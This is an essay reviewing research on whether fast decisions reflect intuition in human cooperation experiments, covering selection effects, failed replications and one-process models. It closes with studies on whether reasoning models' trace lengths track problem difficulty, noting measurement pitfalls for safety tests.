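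Other studies found the opposite. In an earlier dictator game, Marco Piovesan and Erik Wengström found that larger gifts took longer. In *Giving is a question of time*, Lohse, Goeschl and Diederich asked more than 3,400 people whether they wanted to contribute to a real public good. Those who contributed took 40% longer on average, and the researchers linked contributing to deliberation and free-riding to intuition. Researchers who treated fast decisions as intuitive had thus reached opposite conclusions about whether generosity is intuitive.

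### The choice of options can decide which answer is faster

*Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) offers an explanation that doesn't require an intuitive system. People choose quickly when they much prefer one option and slowly when they like both about equally. Psychologists call the distance between the options discriminability, or strength of preference when the choice is a matter of taste. If an experiment has more pairs in which A is clearly better than pairs in which B is clearly better, people will choose A faster on average.

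Krajbich and colleagues illustrate this with an experimenter who offers people pairs of drinks, one ale and one bourbon. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an easy choice takes 2 seconds, a near-tie takes 4, and people split the near-ties evenly. The experimenter happens to pick good ales, so out of 120 pairs, 60 are easy wins for ale, 20 are easy wins for bourbon and 40 are near-ties. People then choose ale 80 times, in 2.5 seconds on average, and bourbon 40 times, in 3 seconds on average. An experimenter who picked better bourbons would find that people chose bourbon faster. Neither result would show that people have an instinct for either drink.

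The researchers then looked for this effect in real choices. In their first data set, 25 people made 70 choices between two ways of dividing money with a stranger, with up to ten seconds for each. One division always gave the chooser more and the stranger less. The average of people's median times was 2.82 seconds for selfish choices and 3.10 seconds for generous ones, a statistically significant difference that made selfishness look intuitive. But people chose the selfish option 64% of the time, which suggests that in many pairs generosity cost a lot and achieved little. The more often someone chose selfishly, the slower their generous choices were relative to their selfish ones (a correlation of 0.6). For people who chose each option about half the time, the gap was close to zero.

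To control for discriminability, Krajbich and colleagues estimated from each person's choices how much weight they gave to the stranger's money, with separate weights for when the chooser was ahead and when the stranger was. They used these weights to calculate how much the person valued each of the two divisions, then measured the difference between the two values. This difference strongly predicted decision times. After controlling for it, they found no detectable difference in decision time between selfish and generous choices (p = 0.38).

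The second data set came from 41 people who each made 216 choices between $25 now and a larger sum later. A standard formula gives the present value of x dollars in t days as

$$V = \frac{x}{1+kt}$$

where k measures the person's impatience. For someone with a k of 0.01 per day, $40 in 60 days is worth exactly $25 today, so the choice is a toss-up. The original experimenters had balanced the offers well. People took the immediate money 53% of the time, and the two kinds of choice took about equally long. Krajbich and colleagues then deliberately spoiled the balance by keeping only 140 choices per person, a subset in which the immediate money was relatively attractive. People took it in 68% of those, and immediate choices now appeared significantly faster, at 1.15 seconds against 1.26. This is the result one would expect if impatience were intuitive, and it came from discarding a third of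 the data. It too vanished when they controlled for the difference in value (p = 0.81).

A null result from 25 people cannot rule out a small difference, and the dictator data left out five more people who had never chosen generously and so had no generous times to compare. The near-zero gap among people who chose each option about equally often is more informative. In the diffusion model, a starting point that leaned towards selfishness would make even these people's selfish choices faster, and the data show little sign of such a lean.

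The mix of requests in a safety test could have the same effect on trace lengths. Assuming that length increases with difficulty, a model's refusals will probably follow shorter traces than its compliant answers if most of the harmful requests are blatant and most of the harmless ones look suspicious. The same model could show the opposite pattern if the harmful requests are subtle and the harmless ones are obviously innocent.

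### Reversing the result on purpose

Krajbich and colleagues also ran the public goods game themselves, with each unit contributed returning 0.3, 0.5 (the original value) or 0.9 to every player. Contributing a unit therefore costs the giver 0.7 at the lowest return but only 0.1 at the highest. They recruited 204 students, had each of them play at all three levels, and analysed the 175 who correctly answered two questions about the game. At each level, they compared the faster half of the players with the slower half.

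| Return per unit | Average contribution | Faster half | Slower half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

The faster half contributed more than the slower half only when contributing was cheap, and far less when it was expensive. If cooperation were the fast response and selfishness the slow one, the faster half should have contributed more at every level. At the original return, the difference was in the opposite direction from the 2012 finding, but it was not significant (p = 0.12). Krajbich and colleagues point out that contributions averaged slightly over half of the money in the 2012 data and slightly under half in theirs. A small difference between the two groups of players might therefore be enough to change which choice was faster.

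This experiment is stronger evidence than the statistical controls because the researchers predicted the reversal and then produced it. As Krajbich and colleagues note, it does not show that people lack an impulse to cooperate. They add that a general bias towards cooperation could exist without a second process to produce it.

### Slow because torn

Rand himself helped replace the original interpretation. In *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015) argued that slow decisions in these games reflect conflict between self-interest and the wish to cooperate. In three of their seven studies, intermediate contributions took longer than very selfish or very generous ones. Two further studies traced differences in decision time to how conflicted people were. When the researchers increased the conflict, people took longer and made more intermediate choices.

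The last two studies separated conflict from reflection. Encouraging people to rely on intuition raised cooperation but did not change how conflicted they felt or how extreme their choices were. If decision time mainly tracks conflict, it can't also be used to measure intuition.

An inverted U of this kind would explain why earlier studies disagreed. In *Cooperation and decision time*, a review that includes pooled data from 1,454 people, Evans and Rand (2018) point out that the overall correlation depends on which extreme is more common. Fast decisions are mostly generous where many people give everything and mostly selfish where many give nothing. They cite evidence that Americans choose cooperation faster than Indians do, and relate this to how common cooperation among strangers is in each country. They still believe intuition favours cooperation, but now base this on experiments that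 manipulate how people decide.

The inverted U doesn't appear everywhere. In a five-person public goods game that Ariel Rubinstein studied, people who contributed exactly half were the fastest and those who contributed everything were the slowest. Half is an easy number to pick for someone who hasn't worked out the payoffs.

Measuring conflict more directly doesn't settle which choice was intuitive either. Kieslich and Hilbig (2014), in *Cognitive conflict in social dilemmas*, tracked people's mouse movements as they chose. Defectors, who acted selfishly, showed more conflict than cooperators, and the researchers inferred that cooperation was the default. Myrseth and Wollbrant (2015), in *Less cognitive conflict does not imply choice of the default option*, objected that conflict does not distinguish a reflexive response from a controlled one. A conflicted defector might have overcome an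 impulse to cooperate, or might have struggled against an impulse to defect and given in.

### Mistakes that look like generosity

In the standard public goods game, the selfish choice is to contribute nothing. A player who misreads the rules and picks a number at random will therefore contribute something and look generous. If hurried players make more mistakes, they will look more generous than slow ones, whatever their preferences.

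Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund (2018), in *Error-Prone Inference from Response Time*, designed a game in which some mistakes are recognizable. Each of four players had $10 and saw a table of payoffs. A player earned most by contributing $3 in the Low version and $7 in the High version. In both, the group earned most when everyone contributed $9. Contributing less than $3 in Low or $7 in High lowered everyone's earnings, including the player's own, so neither a selfish nor a generous person had a reason to do it.

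For example, someone who contributes $5 instead of $3 in the Low version loses 50 cents, and each of the three others gains 50 cents. That could well be generosity. In the High version, someone who contributes $5 instead of $7 also loses 50 cents, but so does each of the others.

The researchers assigned 80 students to each version and let them take as long as they wanted. They counted students as fast if they took less than the median time of 41.5 seconds.

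| | Low version | High version |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish optimum | $3.00 | $7.00 |
| Average contribution, fast players | $5.54 | $6.08 |
| Average contribution, slow players | $4.56 | $7.05 |

In the Low version, the fast players gave more than the slow ones, as in the 2012 study, though the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.072). In the High version, the fast players gave less. Their average was nearly the same in both versions, while the slow players' average was $2.49 higher in the High version. Fast players also made 24 of the 33 recognizable mistakes, but only 17 of the 57 contributions that exactly matched the selfish optimum.

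When 400 players went on to play ten more rounds, with new partners each time, contributions fell towards $3 in the Low versions and rose towards $7 in the High ones. Recognizable mistakes fell from 30% of choices to 8.5%. Correcting mistakes explains both trends, whereas people becoming more selfish with experience could explain only the fall.

Payoff tables are confusing, so Recalde and colleagues repeated the comparison with simpler rules. They gave 40 people the standard game and another 36 a version with a bonus of 60 cents for every dollar contributed, which made it best for everyone to contribute all $8. With the bonus, fast players gave $2.86 on average and slow players gave $6.07. In the standard game, the only one that closely resembled the 2012 experiment, fast players gave slightly less than slow ones, and the difference was not significant. The study therefore shows that quick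 mistakes can look like quick generosity, but not that they produced the 2012 result.

Their findings also seem to conflict with those of Krajbich and colleagues, whose fast players responded strongly to the payoffs. As the return rose from 0.3 to 0.9, the faster half increased their contributions by 56 percentage points and the slower half by only 20. The results likely differ because Krajbich's players saw all three payoffs in turn, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed the comprehension questions. Most of the remaining fast players probably understood the game and knew what they wanted. Recalde's players each saw a single, complicated table, and many of the fast ones probably hadn't worked it out. A short decision time can thus mean that a person found the choice easy or that they ignored most of it, and a 60-token trace before a refusal is ambiguous in the same way.

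### When response times can support a two-process account

Psychologists who favour two-process theories accepted part of this criticism. In *Rethinking fast and slow*, Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) agree that it is a mistake to label a response intuitive because it was fast. They call this mistake the labelling fallacy and point out that prominent two-process theorists had already rejected it. But they argue that Krajbich and colleagues had refuted only one kind of two-process theory. In other two-process theories, people begin to deliberate when they notice a conflict between two initial answers. Experimenters can use response times to test that claim if they control whether there is a conflict.

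Their main example is the base-rate problem. Suppose Paul belongs to a group that is 99.5% nurses, but his description makes him sound like a doctor. Most people go by the description, as 81% of answers did in one experiment by Wim De Neys and Tamara Glumicic. Yet people took about five seconds longer to give that answer than when the numbers and the description agreed. People who went by the numbers were also slower when the two conflicted. This comparison between two versions of a problem doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which answer is intuitive.

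Pennycook and colleagues concede that a one-process model also predicts slower decisions under conflict, so they rely on a more specific result. With less extreme numbers, such as 700 lawyers and 300 engineers instead of 995 and 5, the delay shrank for people who followed the description but did not change for those who followed the numbers. They suggest that with moderate numbers, more people fail to notice the conflict and answer quickly from the description. Those who follow the numbers still have to override the same description, which takes as long as before.

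This is hard to explain with the simplest diffusion model, in which both answers to a given kind of problem take equally long on average, so changing the numbers should change both times or neither. A model with a variable drift rate or starting point might still fit. Pennycook and colleagues show that response times can help researchers choose between specific models when an experiment varies the right feature, but not that a single response time reveals the process that produced it.

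Myrseth and Wollbrant think that even a few seconds may be enough for conscious reflection, so speed alone may not show that a decision was intuitive. A person might also choose while reading the instructions and then appear to decide instantly. In the 2012 data, Myrseth and Wollbrant found that among decisions made within four seconds, where intuition is most plausible, slower people seemed to cooperate *more*. The negative relationship between decision time and cooperation appeared only among slower decisions.

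### Speed as a measure of preference

Decision times are much better evidence of how strongly someone prefers one option to another. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann list this among the main benefits of recording them in their review of the field, *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* (2017). They describe work by Christopher Chabris and colleagues, who estimated people's impatience from response times alone. These estimates predicted behaviour almost as well as estimates based on people's choices.

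This is possible because people are slowest when they are close to indifferent. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between $25 now and various sums in 60 days, and we see only how long each choice takes. If the person hesitates longest at $40, then $40 in 60 days is probably worth about $25 to them now, and solving 25 = 40/(1 + 60k) gives a discount rate k of 0.01 per day. At that rate, $54 in 60 days is worth about $34 now and $27 is worth about $17, so the person should quickly accept the first and quickly reject the second. The method requires many choices from the same person, with amounts that vary in a known way.

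Inferring preferences from decision times also requires people to understand what they are choosing. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann warn that extremely fast or slow responses often come from participants who are not taking the experiment seriously. Recalde and colleagues suggest that times reflect preferences better when people choose repeatedly between familiar products than when they play an unfamiliar game once. Even then, the time does not show where a preference came from. For example, a vegetarian may turn down a steak instantly because of an earlier decision that took months of thought.

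## Experiments that forced people to decide quickly or slowly

When people set their own pace, the quick ones may differ from the slow ones in understanding, generosity or strength of preference. An experimenter can deal with this by randomly assigning half the people to hurry and half to wait. Both groups should then contain about the same mix of generous, selfish and confused people. If the hurried group still gives away more money, and the difference is too large to be chance, the instruction must have caused it.

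Random assignment determines only which instruction people get. Some will miss the deadline anyway, and the best-known result in this field depends on how researchers handle those people's data.

### The ten-second limit

Rand, Greene and Nowak reported two experiments of this kind in 2012, one with online workers and one with students in a laboratory. In both, half of the players in a public goods game had to decide within ten seconds, and the rest had to wait at least ten seconds before deciding. The hurried players contributed more in both experiments. Among the students, the gap was 15.31 percentage points, according to Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*.

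Rand and his colleagues explain such results with the social heuristics hypothesis. Cooperation usually benefits people in everyday life, where they meet again and have reputations to protect, so many make it a habit. In an anonymous one-off game, they follow the habit if they have to decide quickly, but if they have time to think, they notice that contributing costs them money. The hypothesis predicts that hurrying will raise cooperation on average, and that thinking will always push people towards self-interest.

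The published gap leaves out everyone who broke the time rule, about half of the hurried players. With everyone included, the hurried students contributed 49.4% of their money and the others 40.8%. That gap of 8.6 points has a 95% confidence interval from −1.84 to 19.00, so chance could account for it. Gustav Tinghög and colleagues raised this problem in 2013. Neither experiment shows a significant difference when the excluded players are counted. Rand, Greene and Nowak replied that the two experiments combined do show one, with a gap of 6.0 points and an interval from 1.1 to 10.9.

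Tinghög's team also ran its own experiments and found no effect of time pressure on cooperation. The team told players about the time limit in the instructions, which largely solved the problem of missed deadlines. Rand later objected that this warning might have made the game harder to understand. Peter Verkoeijen and Samantha Bouwmeester also found no effect in 2014, even though they excluded players who broke the time rule, as the 2012 paper had.

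### Twenty-one laboratories

Bouwmeester and Verkoeijen then organized a much larger test, in which 21 laboratories in 12 countries repeated the student experiment with 3,596 people. The laboratories followed a common protocol, on which Rand advised, and registered their plans in advance. Each participant received $4 or a similar amount in local money, read that they would personally lose money by contributing, and chose a contribution by moving a slider. The hurried players saw a clock count down from ten to zero, and the others saw one count up.

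The main analysis compared everyone told to decide quickly with everyone told to wait, whether or not they followed the instruction (an intention-to-treat analysis). Players told to decide quickly contributed 0.37 percentage points less than those told to wait (95% confidence interval −2.60 to 1.86). Results from individual laboratories ranged from −9.36 to 7.87 points, about as widely as expected from chance alone.

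Bouwmeester and colleagues then repeated the analysis in the manner of the 2012 paper, without the people who had broken the time rule.

| Extra contribution by the hurried group (percentage points) | Original student experiment | 21 replications |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone included | 8.6 | −0.37 |
| Only people who kept to the time rule | 15.31 | 10.37 |

The second row compares about a third of the hurried players with nearly all of the others, because 65.9% of the hurried players missed the ten-second limit, while only 7.5% of the others answered too soon. Anyone who read only that row would call the replication a success.

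Hurried players contributed more only when the researchers selected people by their decision times. When they kept only newcomers, the hurried ones contributed 2.19 points less than those who had to wait. Rand had suggested that people who have played these games before learn to distrust their habits, which would make the effect clearer among newcomers. When the researchers kept only players who understood the payoffs, the hurried ones contributed 0.64 points less.

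### How dropping slow people creates a gap

Suppose that each group of 200 people has 80 quick deciders, who contribute 70% of their money, and 120 slow deciders, who contribute 50%. Suppose also that the instructions don't affect what anyone contributes. In the hurried group, the quick deciders meet the deadline and the slow ones miss it. In the waiting group, 20 of the quick deciders answer too soon and everyone else waits.

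| | Hurried group | Waiting group |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 200 people | 58% | 58% |
| People who kept to the rule | 80 quick | 60 quick, 120 slow |
| Their average | 70% | 56.7% |

Excluding people who broke the time rules produces a 13.3-point gap between two groups that behaved identically. Most of the gap comes from the hurried group, where the exclusion removes all the slow, less generous people. The waiting group adds a little, because the people it loses are quick and generous. The gap requires only some link between speed and generosity, which Rand, Greene and Nowak had themselves reported when they observed people without a time limit.

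The Danish laboratory's results in the replication resemble this example. Its 107 hurried players contributed 53.5% on average, 7.5 points less than the 61.0% from its 109 waiting players. Only 42 of the hurried players met the time limit, and they contributed 73.3%. The 100 waiting players who waited long enough contributed 60.0%. Excluding everyone who broke the timing rules therefore turned a 7.5-point deficit for the hurried group into a 13.3-point surplus. By subtraction, the 65 hurried players who missed the limit contributed only about 41%, and the nine waiting players who answered too soon contributed about 72%. Nine is a very small group, but quick deciders in this laboratory seem to have given a little over 70% whichever instruction they got.

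In the Spanish laboratory, by contrast, hurried players who met the time limit contributed 44.6% and those who missed it about 44%, so excluding the late players barely changed the result. The hurried group gave 5.6 points less before the exclusions and 5.7 points less after them.

A researcher could easily make the same mistake with a language model by asking it to reason briefly and then discarding the runs with long traces. The remaining runs would contain a larger share of requests that the model can decide with little reasoning. If those are mostly blatantly harmful requests that it refuses, brief reasoning would appear to cause refusals.

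### Rand's defence

In *Reflections on the Time Pressure Cooperation Registered Replication Report*, Rand (2017) conceded that the new data do not demonstrate a causal effect but argued that they do not rule one out. An intention-to-treat analysis dilutes any effect because it averages people who hurried with people who ignored the instruction. The top of the confidence interval was an average effect of 1.86 points. If the deadline affected only the 34.1% of people who met it, an average that large would mean an effect of 5.45 points among them (1.86/0.341).

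This objection is fair, and it means the replication cannot exclude a moderate effect. But 5.45 is only about half of 10.37, so even on Rand's most favourable assumption, something other than the deadline must have produced the rest of the gap among people who followed the rule.

The full 10.37 points could be real only if the deadline also made people who missed it less generous. If we ignore the few waiting players who answered too soon, the effect e on the hurried players who missed the limit has to satisfy

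$$0.341 \times 10.37 + 0.659 \times e = -0.37$$

which gives an e of about −5.9 points. Rand suggests how this might have happened. The original experiments had no clocks, and the replication added them on his advice, in the hope that more people would answer in time. Players who watched the clock reach zero could still choose afterwards. They may have concluded that their choice no longer counted and picked at random, or started to deliberate because nothing had happened, or resented the experimenter. Any of these could have lowered their contributions. He acknowledges that he thought of this explanation only after seeing the results, and the recorded times were too incomplete to test it.

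Rand also looked for direct signs of selection. The laboratories had asked participants about their trust in others, individualism, experience with such games and other characteristics. People who met the deadline were more likely to be men and had spent less time on the instructions, but men contributed slightly less than women, and reading time was unrelated to contributions. When he controlled for all the measured differences, the gap among people who followed the rule was 11.8 points, slightly larger than before.

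That is some evidence against selection by the traits in the questionnaires, but it reveals little about selection by strength of preference, which is the most likely kind. Someone who is sure about giving everything will meet a ten-second deadline more often than someone who is undecided, and both may give the same answer to a question about trust.

Rand's other test compared laboratories. If people who missed the deadline dilute the effect, then dropping them should increase it more in laboratories where the effect among all participants is larger. The correlation between the effect and the increase was 0.36, just short of significance (p = 0.057). When Rand instead dropped selfish people from the hurried group and generous people from the waiting group, the correlation was −0.56. He concluded that excluding people by their compliance is not equivalent to selecting them by generosity.

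The critics never claimed that it was equivalent. They argued that the exclusion selects people by speed, which is only loosely related to generosity. In the invented example above, this still creates a large gap. The test also works only if the true effect differs between laboratories, but the results in the replication varied no more than chance would predict. A correlation of 0.36 across 21 laboratories is therefore weak support for a real effect.

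### Pooling the experiments

Rand's wider case rests on a meta-analysis he published in 2016, which pooled 51 experiments with 15,850 people. Besides time pressure, the experiments had people memorize digits while they chose, tired out their self-control beforehand, or encouraged them to follow their intuition. Promoting intuition increased cooperation in games where selfishness always pays, even with everyone included. Time pressure alone had a small effect, 1.3 points with everyone included and 4.3 points among people who followed the timing rule. Rand takes this as a sign that time pressure is a poor tool for studying intuition, because so few people comply with it.

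Other researchers later repeated the analysis with 44 of Rand's experiments and 36 newer ones, and included every participant. They found an average effect of 2.2 points, about half of what Rand had found on the same basis. Most of this came from six experiments that told people to rely on emotion instead of reason, which raised contributions by about 15 points. Without those six, the average fell to 1 point and was no longer significant (p = 0.076). Time-pressure experiments averaged 0.6 points. If non-compliance had been hiding a real effect, experiments with better compliance should have shown larger effects, but they did not.

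An instruction to rely on emotion may not be a fair test of intuition. Capraro (2019), in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, warns that when an experimenter explicitly mentions intuition or deliberation, people may choose what they think an intuitive or deliberate person is supposed to choose. The word "emotion" might also make people think of kindness. A result like this from six experiments shows that the instruction changes behaviour, but it is weak evidence that generosity comes to mind first.

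*Altruism, fast and slow* pools 22 experiments, with more than 12,000 people, on simple giving, where the recipient has no decision to make. The overall effect of promoting intuition was very close to zero. The paper leaves open whether there is no effect or whether opposite effects in different people cancel out. In *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, Capraro (2024) pooled experiments on honesty, punishment and moral dilemmas as well as cooperation and altruism. He concluded that intuition favours self-preservation, in that people intuitively avoid being harmed, avoid harming others, especially when doing so might put themselves at risk, and dislike ending up with less than someone else.

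Rand's more recent estimate of the effect is fairly close to his critics'. In a 2019 update, he estimated that promoting intuition increases prosocial choices by 3.1% on average, while his critics estimate 1 or 2 points. All of these are far below the 15.31 points from 2012. If the true effect is 1 point, a single experiment would need about 50,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

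### A shorter limit and a game of taking

Ten seconds is also long enough for reflection, and people can decide even earlier, while they read the instructions. In his 2019 review, Capraro explains that experimenters have to announce the limit on the decision screen, because an earlier warning might interfere with reading the rules. Missed deadlines are also a problem, because rejecting late answers removes slow people from the data, while accepting them means that many people will not have hurried. As remedies, Capraro mentions letting people practise on similar games until they are used to answering quickly, or charging them for every second they take.

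In *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions and weak social heuristics*, Isler, Gächter and colleagues (2021) paid people for keeping to the time limits and compared two versions of the public goods game with identical payoffs. In the provision version, each of four players has 10 tokens and can put them into a common pool. In the maintenance version, the pool already holds 40 tokens, and each player can take out up to 10. Leaving 10 tokens in the pool is the same as contributing 10. The researchers expected taking to be more tempting than keeping, so that people would have to restrain a selfish impulse. They call this the self-control account, and it implies that people should cooperate more when they have time to think.

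Their first study, with 2,056 people online, used the usual ten-second limit, and this time 93.6% of the hurried players met it. Hurried players contributed 6.31 tokens on average and players who had to wait contributed 6.43, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.41). Rand had argued that non-compliance hid the effect, but the effect did not appear even when nearly everyone complied. However, the players' own reports suggested that ten seconds had not stopped them from deliberating.

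The second study, with 1,597 new participants, cut the limit to five seconds. Hurried players contributed 6.20 tokens on average and those who had to wait contributed 6.50, so people cooperated slightly more after a delay (p = 0.043). The whole difference came from the maintenance game, where a delay raised contributions by about six percentage points. In the provision game, the one that resembles the 2012 experiments, the time limit did not change the average contribution. In Rand's favour, 4.8% of the players who had to wait in that game contributed nothing, compared with 0.8% of the hurried ones. Isler and colleagues treat this as exploratory because they had not planned the comparison.

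The evidence for selfish intuitions isn't strong either. The effect is small, and the p-value is just below 0.05. The hurried players averaged 5.17 seconds, so some must have missed the limit. Understanding might also matter, since 62% of players in the maintenance game could say which choice would earn them the most, but only 44% in the provision game. The effect of the time limits was no longer significant when the researchers controlled separately for knowing what was best for oneself and for knowing what was best for the group. But in the maintenance game, a delay increased contributions by about as much among players who understood the game as among those who did not.

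Expectations mattered far more than time limits. People's contributions correlated at 0.65 with what they expected others to contribute. Isler and colleagues conclude that most people are willing to cooperate if they expect others to, whether they decide quickly or slowly. Intuitions shift this willingness only a little, they conclude, and the direction depends on the game.

In an open textbook chapter in *Social Heuristics Hypothesis*, Horowitz and Michalaki still treat the dispute as unresolved and call for experiments that induce intuition by means other than time pressure. The evidence no longer supports a large effect of time pressure, but a small effect in either direction remains possible. In 2025 and 2026, researchers have also asked whether fast and slow decisions come from different processes at all, a question that would remain even if everyone agreed on the size of the effect.

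### Would a real effect show two processes?

Even if a very large experiment showed that hurrying people raises their contributions by two points, a single process could explain the result. In the diffusion model, hurrying gives a person's initial lean towards cooperation more influence over the choice. Supporting a two-process theory would require evidence that the slow answer depends on something the fast process cannot provide.

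De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, calls this assumption exclusivity, meaning that intuition produces one response and people can reach the competing response only by deliberating. Rand's side and the self-control side both accept exclusivity, though they disagree about which response is intuitive. Anyone who assumes that a language model can refuse a subtly dangerous request only after a long trace also accepts it.

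To test exclusivity, psychologists ask people to answer the same problem twice. People must give the first answer at once, often while holding something in memory, and can take as long as they like over the second. In a typical problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents, because the bat then costs $1.05. If exclusivity holds, people who end up with 5 cents should mostly start with 10 and correct themselves. But those who give the right answer after reflection often gave it the first time too. De Neys reports the same pattern in moral dilemmas and in games about sharing money, where people who make a selfish choice after reflection typically made it at once as well.

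De Neys does not deny that deliberation can change an answer, but corrections are too rare to support the idea that one kind of answer comes only from deliberation. Experiments that limit deliberation also suggest this. In one of the largest, accuracy on a wide range of reasoning problems fell from 62% to 52% when people could not deliberate properly, so most of the people who could solve the problems could apparently do so without much thought.

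A defender of exclusivity can reply that the first answers involved a little deliberation. De Neys answers that stricter deadlines and heavier memory tasks usually don't change the results, but he admits that this can never settle the matter. No two-process theory states how many seconds make a decision deliberate, so a defender can always say that the deadline was too long.

De Neys also argues that exclusivity makes it hard to explain why anyone starts to deliberate. The usual account is that people deliberate when their intuition conflicts with the answer deliberation would give. But if only deliberation can produce that answer, they would have to deliberate before they could notice the conflict. If intuition can suggest both answers, they can notice the conflict without deliberating first. This argument doesn't show that there is only one process. De Neys says it applies equally to one-process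 and two-process theories, which differ over whether intuition and deliberation are different in kind or only in degree.

Forst and Glöckner (2026) tested that difference more directly in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*. They gave 128 people 60 choices between two stocks. For each choice, four experts said whether each stock would do well, and the screen showed how often each expert had been right before. Without setting a deadline, they asked 67 participants to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the other 61 to decide consciously and take their time.

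People can combine the experts' advice in several ways. Suppose one expert, who is right 80% of the time, prefers stock A, and three others, who are right 70%, 65% and 60% of the time, prefer stock B. Someone who follows only the best expert will pick A, and someone who counts votes will pick B. A third person might weight each expert by how far their accuracy exceeds the 50% expected from guessing. That gives 30 points for A and 20 + 15 + 10 = 45 for B, so this person also picks B. If deliberation is a separate, rule-based process, people who take their time should use step-by-step rules like these more often.

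The alternative was a network model that represents each expert and each stock as a node. Activation spreads from the experts to the stocks they favour and back, so experts who support the leading stock gain influence during the decision. The process stops when the network is stable. The number of rounds this takes predicts the decision time, and the final difference in activation between the stocks predicts the person's confidence. Forst and Glöckner fitted all the models to people's choices, decision times and confidence together.

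The instructions worked. Decisions took 5.6 seconds in the intuitive group and 9.2 seconds in the deliberate group, and the share of correct choices was 87% and 91% respectively. But the mix of strategies did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.29). Across both groups, the network model was the best fit for 59% of people, the weighted sum for 28%, and the simpler rules for 13%. Decision times also support the network model, because people were slower when the experts disagreed, even though the screen always showed the same amount of information. Someone working through a fixed sum would take about equally long each time. The network model also predicted decision times better in the deliberate group than in the intuitive group, whereas it should have predicted them less well if deliberation had replaced the network process with rules.

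This experiment is good evidence that people can spend 65% longer on a decision, and decide somewhat better, without any sign of a different process. It is weaker evidence that the process was the same. With about 60 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate shift in strategies, and the network model predicted individual decision times only loosely, with an average correlation of 0.25. Purcell (2025), a conference abstract, also reports model fits suggesting that one mechanism may underlie both kinds of thinking, but the checks on those models were still under way.

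Forst and Glöckner warn against concluding that intuition and deliberation are identical, because tasks that require people to search for information or work through several steps might well involve a different process. They also did not fit a diffusion model, in which wider decision boundaries could explain the slower and more accurate choices. They doubt that this would explain everything, because wider boundaries would normally make people more confident, and the deliberate group was no more confident than the intuitive group.

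## Do models write longer traces on harder cases?

People tend to decide slowly when their options are close, whether one mental process or two produce the choice. If language models likewise write more tokens when their options are close, trace length could indicate how hard a case was, even if it didn't show how the model decided it. Most of the evidence comes from puzzles with right answers, but one large experiment used a task fairly close to a safety decision.

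In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) gave the same problems to people and to DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. The problems came from seven tasks: sums in digits, sums in words, syllogisms, judging whether statements are consistent, working out relations (if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, who is tallest?), everyday judgements about causes, and puzzles where the solver infers a rule from coloured grids. The researchers timed people but counted the model's tokens, because a model's processing time depends more on its hardware than on the effort it puts into a problem (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*).

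*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports correlations between people's average time on each problem and the number of tokens in the model's trace. Both measures have a few very large values, so researchers in this field usually take logarithms first, which makes a doubling count the same anywhere on the scale. Within single tasks, the correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.57. A correlation of 0.57 means one measure accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. Across tasks, the correlation was 0.97.

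The second number is less impressive than it looks because it is based on seven averages, one per task, and the tasks differ enormously in difficulty. Sums were the easiest for both people and the model, and the grid puzzles were the hardest. Any measure that puts sums at one end and grid puzzles at the other will produce a high correlation. Someone studying refusals usually wants to compare requests of roughly the same type, so the within-task correlations are more relevant.

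Some of the within-task correlation could reflect problem length. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Henry Arthur controlled for this and used a new task, in which 120 people and several models chose the better of two explanations for a short story. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and "they had to make it seem like part of the act." The choices were that he jumped up in front of everyone or that his phone rang during a performance. Across 160 such items, the correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55, with DeepSeek-R1 at 0.33. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model told to think step by step, reached 0.20, and the gap between it and R1 could be due to chance (p = 0.217). The link between length and difficulty is therefore real but moderate, and it may not depend entirely on reasoning models' special training.

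### Long traces for trivial sums

In early 2026, the journal that published the study printed three critical letters, and de Varda's group replied to each. In one of them, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) looked at 12 of the original sums. People took longer to add two-digit numbers than one-digit numbers, but the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b wrote about the same number of tokens for both. Models can also write at length about 2 + 2. When Vankov and colleagues varied the length of the traces, accuracy hardly changed in five of six tasks. They suspect that the training data paired difficult problems with long worked solutions, and that models reproduce this pattern without allocating extra computation to harder problems.

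De Varda's group replied that the sums show a floor effect. Token counts do rise with complexity, but they can't differ much among the easiest sums because every trace has to restate the sum and give an answer.

Hu and Wang tested this on 168 arithmetic problems with two gpt-oss models. They compared subtraction with addition, sums that require carrying with sums that don't, three numbers with two, and two-digit numbers with one-digit numbers. The models used more tokens on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. Those 48 are closer to 16 comparisons made three times, because each was run at three effort settings, which barely changed the length of the arithmetic traces. The one exception was a comparison of digit counts, the feature that Vankov and colleagues had examined.

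The details are more persuasive than the count. Carrying slowed people significantly when the sums were in digits (p = 0.007) but not when they were in words (p = 0.26), and the larger model's token counts followed the same pattern. A habit of writing more about anything that looks difficult probably wouldn't produce this pattern.

Vankov and colleagues seem to be right about very easy problems, but wrong if they mean that trace length doesn't respond to difficulty in general. In a safety test, blatantly harmful requests may be as easy as 2 + 2. If a model refuses all of them without difficulty, a 60-token trace and a 100-token trace may differ only in wording.

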